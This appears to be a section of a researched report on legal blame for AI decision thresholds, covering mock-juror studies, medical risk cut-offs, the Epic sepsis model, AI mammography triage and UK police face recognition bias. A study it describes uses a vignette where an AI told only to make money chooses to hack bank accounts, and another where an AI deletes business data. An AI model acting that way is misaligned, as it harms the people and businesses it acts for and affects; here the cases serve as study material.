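The AI's support raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. When the AI advised the unusual high dose, doctors therefore scored higher for following the advice (5.09) than for giving the standard dose instead (4.55). This result surprised legal scholars who had expected malpractice law to punish doctors for following unusual AI advice.

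A larger team including all three researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Subtracting the ratings in the same way gives the value of the AI's support in each group:

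| Participants | Standard dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The American pattern held, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. The cause is uncertain because opinions about AI may have changed, and the later study also worded its question differently. The results of 0.07 for the German adults and 0.24 for the doctors could be due to chance. The doctors' result of 0.76 is more reliable, and it suggests that medical experts can also be harsher on a colleague who overrides a machine to do something unusual.

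Neither study included a doctor who had no AI, so they cannot show whether doctors are blamed less when the AI agrees with them or more when it disagrees. Bernstein's bleed case suggests mostly the latter, because doctors did not clearly fare better when the software agreed with them than when they had no AI. In all these experiments, the advice that the doctor rejected appeared to be right in hindsight. The recommendations came without a confidence score, so the results do not show whether jurors would forgive a doctor for rejecting advice that had barely reached the confidence threshold.

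### Blaming the AI itself

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens when jurors blame an AI system, which cannot be a defendant. They recruited 199 people in the US through the survey platform Prolific and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one story, criminals cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted important business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again.

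About 36% of participants initially gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Three of them divided the fault identically at first but differed after the AI was removed:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror 1 afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror 2 afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror 3 afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

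Juror 1 moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Juror 2 roughly preserved the original proportions among the three remaining parties. Juror 3 gave the deployer less than before and increased the victim's share from 10% to 25%. On a $100,000 loss, if each defendant owes only its own share and the user cannot pay, the victim collects $55,000 under Juror 1's division, $47,000 under Juror 2's and $30,000 under Juror 3's.

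The study calls this shift "blame leakage" and measures it in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault. By that measure, some fault leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, including Juror 2's. The second assumes that the remaining parties should keep their original proportions of blame, which lowers the figure to 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actively favored the deployer, because the higher one depends on a moral assumption about who should bear the AI's fault. Even the 27% does not show that deployers benefit on average, since jurors such as Juror 1 gave them more than a proportional share.

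Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would change their findings after learning the financial consequences, such as the rule in some states that victims who are at least 50% at fault receive nothing. Very few answers crossed such a threshold after jurors learned the rule, though one juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving essentially the same reasons as before. The paper proposes making every careless deployer and user of generative AI liable for the victim's full compensation. That would help victims when the user cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers where the AI's fault shifted only to the victim.

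The study's "deployer" can include the developer, because the two companies can divide the cost by contract. The study therefore does not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer that chose a default threshold and a hospital that kept it. Colorado's courts will have to make a similar division in discrimination cases.

### Blame for developers, companies and users

People tend to blame whoever they think made the harmful choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants' blame averaged 86.7 out of 100 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had only told the AI to make money and the AI chose the method, average blame fell to 49.7 for the user and rose to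 73.7 for the AI.

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) compared ordinary drivers and soldiers with people who relied on self-driving cars or robot soldiers. Participants shifted blame from the human to others when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm. People might similarly shift blame from a shop to the developer if the shop never learned that its camera had an adjustable threshold.

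In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants blamed the two developers about equally, with average ratings of roughly 80 out of 100. This suggests that a developer avoids little blame by skipping the tests, and it resembles Viscusi's finding that most mock jurors would punish even a carmaker that had done no risk analysis.

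The comparison is confounded because the users also differed. In the story where the developer knew the risk, the user deliberately ordered a crime, while in the story where the developer ran no tests, the user had only asked for money. The criminal user may have drawn blame away from the developer that knew. The experiment also did not vary whether the developer wrote its findings down.

Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but barely affected the blame on the AI. If the same happens in medicine, the first *NEJM AI* experiment may overstate how harshly jurors would judge a radiologist when the developer is also on trial. The radiologist would therefore want jurors to hear who set the threshold, even if the developer were not a defendant.

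The radiologist's own role could matter as well. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults judged a human reviewer after a flawed legal decision. On a seven-point scale, they rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI only organized documents and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis. This suggests that people hold a human somewhat less responsible when that person has little control, contrary to the strongest version of the moral crumple zone. But the evidence is weak, because the versions of the scenario differed in several ways at once and the records include no reason why 18 potential participants dropped out.

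### From vignettes to verdicts

All of these participants read short stories in which the facts were settled. In a trial, lawyers would argue about whether the bleed was visible, whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped and which error rate was relevant. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors would also hear from opposing medical experts, whose testimony could strengthen or weaken the effect of the AI's advice. One sentence about a false discovery rate may influence jurors less when they have also heard several days of testimony and seen a badly injured patient in the courtroom.

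Like Viscusi's mock jurors, the participants answered alone. Of 12 jurors who resembled those in the bleed experiment, about nine would initially side with the patient if the radiologist had dismissed an alert, but only about six would if they also knew the false discovery rate. If the initial majority usually persuades the rest, disclosing the rate would help the radiologist even more after deliberation than the individual answers suggest. But it could help less if one juror explained that a 50% false discovery rate means an even chance of a bleed.

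Online samples also differ from juries because researchers can screen participants for comprehension. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the conclusions. Courts have no such check, and some jurors will misunderstand an error rate. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but both sides still bargain based on what they think a jury would do. These experiments are more useful for predicting which facts will help each side than how often a radiologist will lose.

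### The missing experiment

Several experiments have used a confidence threshold, but no published one appears to have varied who set it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real risk scores from 1 to 10 for criminal defendants, treating scores up to 5 as advice to grant bail and higher scores as advice to deny it. Participants blamed AI and human advisers about equally for bad outcomes, but the study did not measure whom they held responsible for setting the cutoff between 5 and 6.

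*Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, by McManus and Rutchick, may be the closest existing test. They described a fatal crash and varied features of the self-driving car, including whether the manufacturer or the owner had programmed it. Participants blamed owners less when the car was in control, unless the owners had programmed it themselves. By analogy, people would blame a hospital more for changing a threshold than for leaving it alone. But the participants were judging a choice about whom a car should kill, which is much more dramatic than adjusting a threshold.

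A direct test could use one of the 15 patients whose bleed A would have caught and B missed. The software raises no alert, the radiologist reaches the scan hours later, and the patient suffers brain damage. Participants would read one of three accounts of the threshold:

- The developer locked the software at B.
- B was the default, and the hospital never opened the settings page.
- The developer supplied A as the default, and the hospital changed it to B.

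The experiment should also vary the written record. One group would hear a witness say which party was responsible for the setting and that it knew the error rates. A second would hear the same witness and see a log with the threshold, the date and a name. A third would also see a note, written before the injury, with a prediction of 20 misses per 10,000 scans and the reasons B was still the better choice. Because the responsible party has the same knowledge in every version, any difference in blame would come from the documents. For the unopened default, the developer would have to be the party with that knowledge.

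Those choices produce nine versions, and a tenth that never mentioned a threshold would show whether mentioning one helps the radiologist. Participants would decide whether each party was liable, divide the fault by percentage and set any punitive damages. They should judge the developer and the hospital separately, as participants did in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) when judging how much blame a hiring system, its developer and the company using it each deserved for rejecting an applicant.

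The most useful comparison would test whether a log adds more to the hospital's liability when the hospital changed the threshold than when it kept the default. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between those two effects would take nearly 800 people per version, or about 8,000 in all. The bleed experiment had about 130 per version, enough to reliably detect a gap between two versions only if it was at least about 17 points. A smaller follow-up could then present the most important versions to groups that hear lawyers for both sides and deliberate.

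The effect of the explanatory note is the hardest to predict. Disclosing error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case, while a written risk analysis often increased the damages in Viscusi's studies, possibly because the radiologist had not chosen the software's error rates. A hospital that cited its 20 expected misses would be defending the result of its own decision.

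## Thresholds in medicine: surveys, guidelines and trials

A hospital that recorded 20 expected misses would be following a practice that is decades old in medicine. Professional bodies publish the chance of missed disease they will accept, often with reasons, and doctors rely on those numbers every day. Their experience is some of the best evidence on how far a written threshold protects the people who follow it.

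### Two numbers with reasons attached

American radiologists sort mammogram findings into standard categories known as BI-RADS. The "probably benign" category is for findings with at most a 2% chance of being cancer. A woman in this category usually has another scan about six months later instead of a biopsy. The purpose, according to *BI-RADS 3*, is to reduce false positives while still catching early cancers. By the threshold formula, a 2% cut-off for biopsies implies that a miss, which usually means finding a cancer some months late, is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

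Radiologists look for certain features, such as a single mass with a clear outline, rather than calculating a probability for each woman. The 2% describes the whole group of women who have those features. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports cancer in 0.39% of cases within two years, while *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study that found 1.86%. Both rates are below the limit, but at the lower one about 256 women need follow-up for each cancer found. Radiologists also disagree about which findings belong in the category, so two of them can follow the same 2% rule and treat the same woman differently.

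England has a similar threshold for family doctors. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the body that advises the health service, generally recommends urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% chance of cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. NICE says its committee wanted to improve diagnosis and chose 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical drawbacks. The committee accepted a lower threshold for children and did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can easily order, such as chest X-rays. The threshold formula supports both exceptions, since a child may lose more from a missed cancer and a false alarm is less serious when the test is cheap.

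The 3% threshold has less evidence behind it than its influence suggests. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, say that it came from clinical consensus and that researchers have barely evaluated the effect of lowering the threshold to 3%. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, used the records of about 151,000 patients to estimate the effect of lowering it further. A threshold of 2% would make 8% more cases eligible for urgent investigation, and a threshold of 1% would make 136% more eligible. A committee that considered only the harm of a missed cancer would overlook this difference.

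Nicholson and colleagues also warn against confusing a group's average risk with an individual's. Women who reach the cut-off on a blood test for ovarian cancer have an average risk of 9%, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only about 1%. Similarly, about 8.8% of the scans the bleed detector flags at threshold A show a bleed, but only 1.9% of those between A and B do. A hospital that quoted the 8.8% to justify choosing A would be describing its average alert, although the choice depended on the alerts between A and B.

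Doctors do not have to follow the guideline, and NICE says it does not override their responsibility to the individual patient. In Moore and colleagues' study, there were about a fifth fewer urgent appointments than eligible cases. A doctor who does follow the guideline can point to a public threshold with published reasons, but may still have to explain why it suited the patient.

### The heart attacks that doctors expect to miss

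Emergency doctors know that a few of the patients they send home with chest pain will turn out to have a serious heart problem. In 2013, Martin Than and colleagues asked emergency clinicians in several countries how large a risk they would accept. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that most emergency physicians accept a miss rate below 1%, and it found that Dutch family doctors aimed for between 0.1% and 1.0%.

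The 1% is a share of the patients sent home, so it is a false omission rate. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain and 100 of them have a serious heart problem. If doctors send 700 people home and seven of them have the problem, those seven are 1% of the patients sent home but 7% of the serious cases.

The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of discharged patients had a heart problem if the count included planned procedures and badly narrowed arteries, which fails the 1% standard. The rate was 0.5%, or five patients out of 926, if the count included only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures to restore blood flow, which meets the standard.

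Fear of lawsuits may have helped push the accepted rate so low. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* describes decisions about chest pain as variable and "often influenced by level of perceived medical and legal risk". A doctor who misses a heart attack may be sued, while the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of a needless test. A doctor who says she would accept a 1% risk may therefore be partly reporting what she needs to do to protect herself. This makes the surveys better evidence of what doctors customarily do, which matters in a malpractice case, than of what would be best for patients.

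### Does following the rules protect the doctor?

In 1999 an American doctor, Daniel Merenstein, discussed the PSA test for prostate cancer with a 53-year-old patient. The test is often inaccurate and can lead to harmful treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The patient declined the test, and Merenstein recorded the discussion. Another doctor later ordered the test without discussing it with the patient, and the result led to a diagnosis of cancer.

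*Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) describes the patient's lawsuit. He denied that the discussion had taken place, and two doctors testified that the standard of care in Virginia was simply to do the test. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training program liable, although he had followed national guidelines. The case set no precedent, and nobody knows how typical it was, but it shows that a guideline may not protect a defendant if local doctors testify that they ignore it.

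Researchers later presented two versions of the case to 47 people acting as jurors. When the doctor's notes did not mention a discussion, 17% thought he had met the standard of care, compared with 72% when the notes recorded one. All the participants then watched a video that explained the test to patients, and 94% said the doctor would have met the standard if he had given the patient the video and noted that he had done so. Expert testimony may have decided the real trial, but the participants heard none. Durand and colleagues found only five relevant studies of any kind and concluded there was too little evidence to say whether shared decisions reduce lawsuits.

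Two later experiments suggest that involving patients in decisions reduces the wish to complain, though by very different amounts. In *Does greater patient involvement in healthcare decision-making affect malpractice complaints?*, Birkeland, Bismark and colleagues (2021) gave 6,756 Danish men different stories about the PSA test and asked how likely they would be to complain, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.16 when the doctor decided alone and 2.00 when doctor and patient decided together. The gap was larger, 2.52 against 2.19, when the man had no test and later learned that he had untreatable cancer, which is the story that most resembles a threshold set too high. If the doctor had gently steered him away from the test, the average was 2.58.

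The other experiment, by Elizabeth Schoenfeld and colleagues, described a bad outcome after possible appendicitis. HealthLeaders reports that the 800 participants were 80% less likely to want a lawyer if the doctor had shared the decision with them, even briefly. *Shared Decision-Making in ED Mitigates Malpractice Risk* attributes this to patients taking on some responsibility for a choice when they help to weigh the options. But the participants were responding to a story, and it is much easier to say you would call a lawyer than to hire one.

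If that explanation is right, a confidence threshold gives a hospital little of this protection. A patient who arrives with a suspected bleed takes no part in choosing between A and B, and may be unconscious. Putting patients on the committee that sets the threshold would help show that the hospital had considered their interests, but the hospital would still have no record of this patient accepting the risk. Washington State offers doctors extra legal protection if they use a certified decision aid, but that protection applies to claims that a doctor failed to inform the patient.

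### When the vendor suggests the number

Epic Systems sold hospitals the Epic Sepsis Model and suggested a threshold for its alerts. More than half of American hospitals used the company's software for patient records in 2021. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) explains that each hospital could choose the score that triggered an alert. The University of Michigan's hospital used 6, and many others used 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

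*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at that hospital. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. About 88% of its alerts were false.

The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all the sepsis cases, though some press reports said 7% of the cases that doctors had missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still got timely antibiotics. About 870 patients, including these 183, therefore did not get antibiotics in time, and the model flagged roughly 21% of them, which is still a poor result.

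Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that "each health system needs to set thresholds" to balance false alarms against missed cases for each type of user. She also reports that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The university's hospital used that threshold, so the setup was hardly hypothetical. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already two-thirds.

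Epic's reply therefore shifts responsibility to the hospital for a problem that the hospital could not solve by changing the threshold. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, while Epic had promised at least 76% in its information sheet. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when doctors intervened. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, which found that the model looked accurate partly because it used information from tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

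The hospital could still have discovered this by testing the model on its own patients, and Epic said that administrators could see the full formula. It would probably be fair to blame Epic for the quality of the scores and for its recommended range, and the hospital for never checking how using that range affected its patients.

A doctor who follows NICE's threshold has a stronger defence than a hospital that follows Epic's. NICE had no product to sell, published its reasons and exceptions, and set a threshold that doctors across the country use. A court that defers to medical custom has less reason to defer to a vendor's suggestion. The advantage of a software threshold is that the vendor or its customers can quickly test it on thousands of past patients.

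Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found it better than the original at every one. They also looked for the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
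|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients without sepsis | 87% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

No single recommended threshold could have given these hospitals the same sensitivity. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and including them lowers the share caught at a threshold of 14 to about 42%. No threshold would have helped them, so a plaintiff among them would have to blame the decision to rely on the software or the delay in the blood count.

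The threshold alone does not determine the number of alerts either, because the software recalculates the score so often. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the new version at a threshold of 25. It found that 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted by hospital stay, but that there were about 24 false alerts for every true one when counted by individual prediction. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, but a log would then have to include the silencing rule as well as the threshold for anyone to work out why a nurse saw no alert.

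As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. Those organizations could have said in 2018 that they trusted the vendor, but that excuse is much weaker now that several published studies have described the original's failings.

### One reader or two

In the Swedish mammography trial, the threshold determined how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening program. In the trial, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, so screening 100 women took about 110 readings instead of 200.

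*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual two readers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026), or about 82 cancers against 93. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI screening was not worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

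Few AI thresholds have such strong evidence. But radiologists in the AI group also used the software to help them find cancers, so the trial tested the threshold and this help together and cannot show that 10 was the best cut-off.

Some cancers will inevitably be in the one-reader group. In the study of different versions, which used past Norwegian mammograms, the trial's version of the software gave scores below 10 to 12.9% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers scoring below 10 fell to 6.5%, while the share of interval cancers barely changed. A screening program that installed the update and kept the cut-off at 10 would therefore send different women to a second reader, and could rely on the trial a little less confidently.

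If the single reader overlooks a visible cancer in a scan that scored 9, she is responsible for her own reading, as she would be if a colleague had also read the scan. The screening program is responsible for removing the second reader, and can best defend that decision by citing the trial. The developer is responsible if the scores are worse than it claimed. To win a negligence case against the program, the patient would usually have to show that a second radiologist would probably have caught the cancer, which is hard if many good radiologists would have missed it. In Sweden, the patient may not have to blame anyone, because patients there can receive compensation for avoidable injuries without proving negligence.

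The program could also tell her in its defense that, before anyone knew who had cancer, AI screening gave every woman at least as good a chance of having it found.

A more drastic rule would leave low-scoring scans unread. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated, from a sample with unusually many cancers, that skipping scans scored from 1 to 5 would spare radiologists 54% of the readings but miss 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found. No radiologist would be to blame for those 15 misses, and responsibility would fall on whoever chose the cut-off and whoever built the software.

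The cut-off may also change how radiologists read. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an interim detection rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women in the trial's AI group. If 10,000 women have 60 detectable cancers and 87% of those cancers score 10, about one in 19 scans in the two-reader group shows cancer, against about one in 1,100 in the other group. A radiologist who knows which group she is reading might look less carefully at scans that almost never show cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, published in March 2026, is about such biases in reading breast images with AI. To measure the effect of the cut-off, researchers would have to give radiologists the same scans under different triage rules and count the cancers they missed. Without such a study, a court would find it hard to separate a radiologist's own fault from the influence of the triage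 rule.

### What American regulators require

American regulators require developers to report how well their products perform, but no general rule specifies where they must set the threshold. For example, the FDA's rule for software that diagnoses eye disease requires developers to test sensitivity, specificity and the chance that a positive or negative result is correct. The summary for the 2023 bleed detector also lists results at several thresholds, which is more useful to a hospital that can choose between them.

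Much hospital software has avoided this review. MedCity News reported in 2021 that hospitals were using many models that had never been marketed and that the FDA had never examined. A 2024 federal rule on electronic health records was meant to fill part of this gap. It required companies such as Epic to give hospitals information about their predictive models, including each model's intended use, training data and measured performance. The rule did not single out the alert threshold, and in December 2025 the health department proposed to drop the requirement.

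### A developer that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, an American company, has taken on responsibility that most developers try to leave with their customers. Its software examines eye photographs of people with diabetes and decides whether they should see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, said in AMA's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* that doctors are liable for their own medical decisions, "and rightfully so". But he said in an interview with Digital Diagnostics that with autonomous AI, "the medical decision is made by a computer".

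The company says that it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed, and that it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has called on all developers of autonomous medical AI to do the same. Even without this commitment, the company could hardly have relied on the learned intermediary rule, because there is no doctor between it and the patient.

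A company that accepts liability may not have to pay for every miss. In the trial that led the FDA to authorize the system in 2018, its sensitivity was 87%, so it missed about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. One of those patients might still have to show that the system was defective or that the company had been careless. But she would not have to work out whether to sue the clinic, which did not choose the threshold.

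Under this arrangement, the company that sets the threshold also knows its error rates and bears the liability. The company also has a reason to set the threshold too low, because a missed case could lead to a claim against it, while a needless referral burdens patients and specialists. The trial's targets limited this incentive by requiring a specificity of at least 82.5% as well as a sensitivity of at least 85%.

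## Thresholds in face recognition by police and shops

Digital Diagnostics sets its own threshold and answers for the errors, but the public does not know what threshold the UK's main police face recognition system uses. The government has published the system's error rates at five settings but has refused to say which setting the police use. Journalists have obtained documents showing that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce racial bias, then lowered it again a month later.

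### Error rates at five settings

British police who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office (the interior ministry) bought the search software from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month. The software lists the most similar faces that reach the threshold, a trained operator examines them, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. A false match harms someone who is not the suspect but whose old custody photograph looks similar.

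The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office. The laboratory compared pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets with about 180,000 police photographs. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent from it for 3,914. The first column of percentages below is the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person. The other columns are the share of the 3,914 searches that returned at least one wrong face.

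| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong face, all volunteers | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

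At a threshold of 0.80, searches for white women returned a wrong face 0.1% of the time, and searches for Black women did so about 100 times as often. At 0.70, the rate for white women was 14.9%, and the rate for Black women was less than five times as high. Lowering the threshold widened the gap between the two groups from about 10 percentage points to 57, but someone defending the lower threshold could cite the smaller ratio to say that it is far less biased.

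A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test, but the rate of correct matches differed by race. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Missed matches mostly harm victims of crime, whose cases may go unsolved.

The number of people harmed in each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but would be 9% of the false matches. White men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the false matches, still the largest share of any group.

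The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, so the police probably use a threshold in that range. The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances seem to include the setting police normally use.

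Actual error rates could be quite different. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, but police often have only a blurred camera image. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

### A month at a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the response, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following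 month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The harm to investigations would have depended on how many of the lost matches were correct. If the higher threshold had performed as 0.90 did in the test, it would have removed every false match and about 8% of the correct ones. The 14 searches in every 100 that still returned a match would then all have found the right person. Before the change, about 15 would have done so and another 41 would have produced only wrong faces, so the police would have lost about one good lead per 100 searches and eliminated 41 useless ones.

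A high threshold might instead have removed thousands of good leads, because correct matches from blurred images tend to score lower. The police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches, but the council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, measure the damage by the number of leads rather than by how many led to the right person. Counting alerts before and after a change shows how much work the threshold creates, but not whether that work was worth doing, which depends on the true identities.

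The effect of raising the threshold also depends on where it starts. In 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, moving from 0.70 to 0.75 loses three correct matches and prevents false matches in 195 searches, according to the laboratory's figures. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct matches and prevents false matches in 25 searches. Almost anyone would accept the first trade, but the second is worthwhile only if a false match is at least about two-thirds as bad as a missed suspect. Because the setting is secret, outsiders cannot tell which kind of trade the police rejected.

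The police forces that complained were also poorly placed to weigh missed matches against false ones. A detective notices when a search returns nothing. A false match wastes some of the detective's time, but it may do much more harm to the person it wrongly identifies.

### What the documents changed

When the Home Office published the test in December 2025, it stressed that it had responded to the findings by buying a new algorithm, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. Without the documents, the government could have presented the bias as a recent discovery. The documents showed that police chiefs had known about the problem for over a year and had given up a less biased setting because of its "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". In an American product case, a plaintiff would have to argue that such an alternative was feasible, but here the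 police had already used it.

The record could help the police in one respect, because it is proof that the council considered the bias in the national database. British public bodies must give "due regard" to equality when they make decisions, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live face recognition partly because the force had not properly considered whether it might discriminate. A court could still ask whether the council gave the bias enough weight, since it apparently did not know how many good leads it was protecting.

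Keeping the test private also damaged the police's relations with their regulators. A deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

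The lack of evidence of harm is hard to interpret. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match. People who never learn why they were questioned cannot complain about the software.

### Does human review answer the charge?

The Home Office's main defense was that software never decides who becomes a suspect, because trained people check every possible match. The laboratory did not test this, as human review was outside the scope of its study. If reviewers rejected 95% of false matches for every group, the rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 0.005% for white women. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but a Black woman's risk would still be about 100 times as high as a white woman's. To remove the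 disparity, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches for the groups in which the software makes the most errors.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a search of the national database wrongly matched his face. Thames Valley Police told him in a letter that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. But the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that its officers had looked at the images themselves before arresting him. If that is right, the force defended the arrest as fair by citing the same review that was supposed to catch the software's mistake.

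Choudhury is suing the force that acted on the match, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, published by his barristers' chambers, Doughty Street. He is seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. The national council set the threshold, and the officers who compared the photographs may have had no say in it. They could end up in the moral crumple zone, though officers who arrest someone because of a resemblance have also made a serious mistake.

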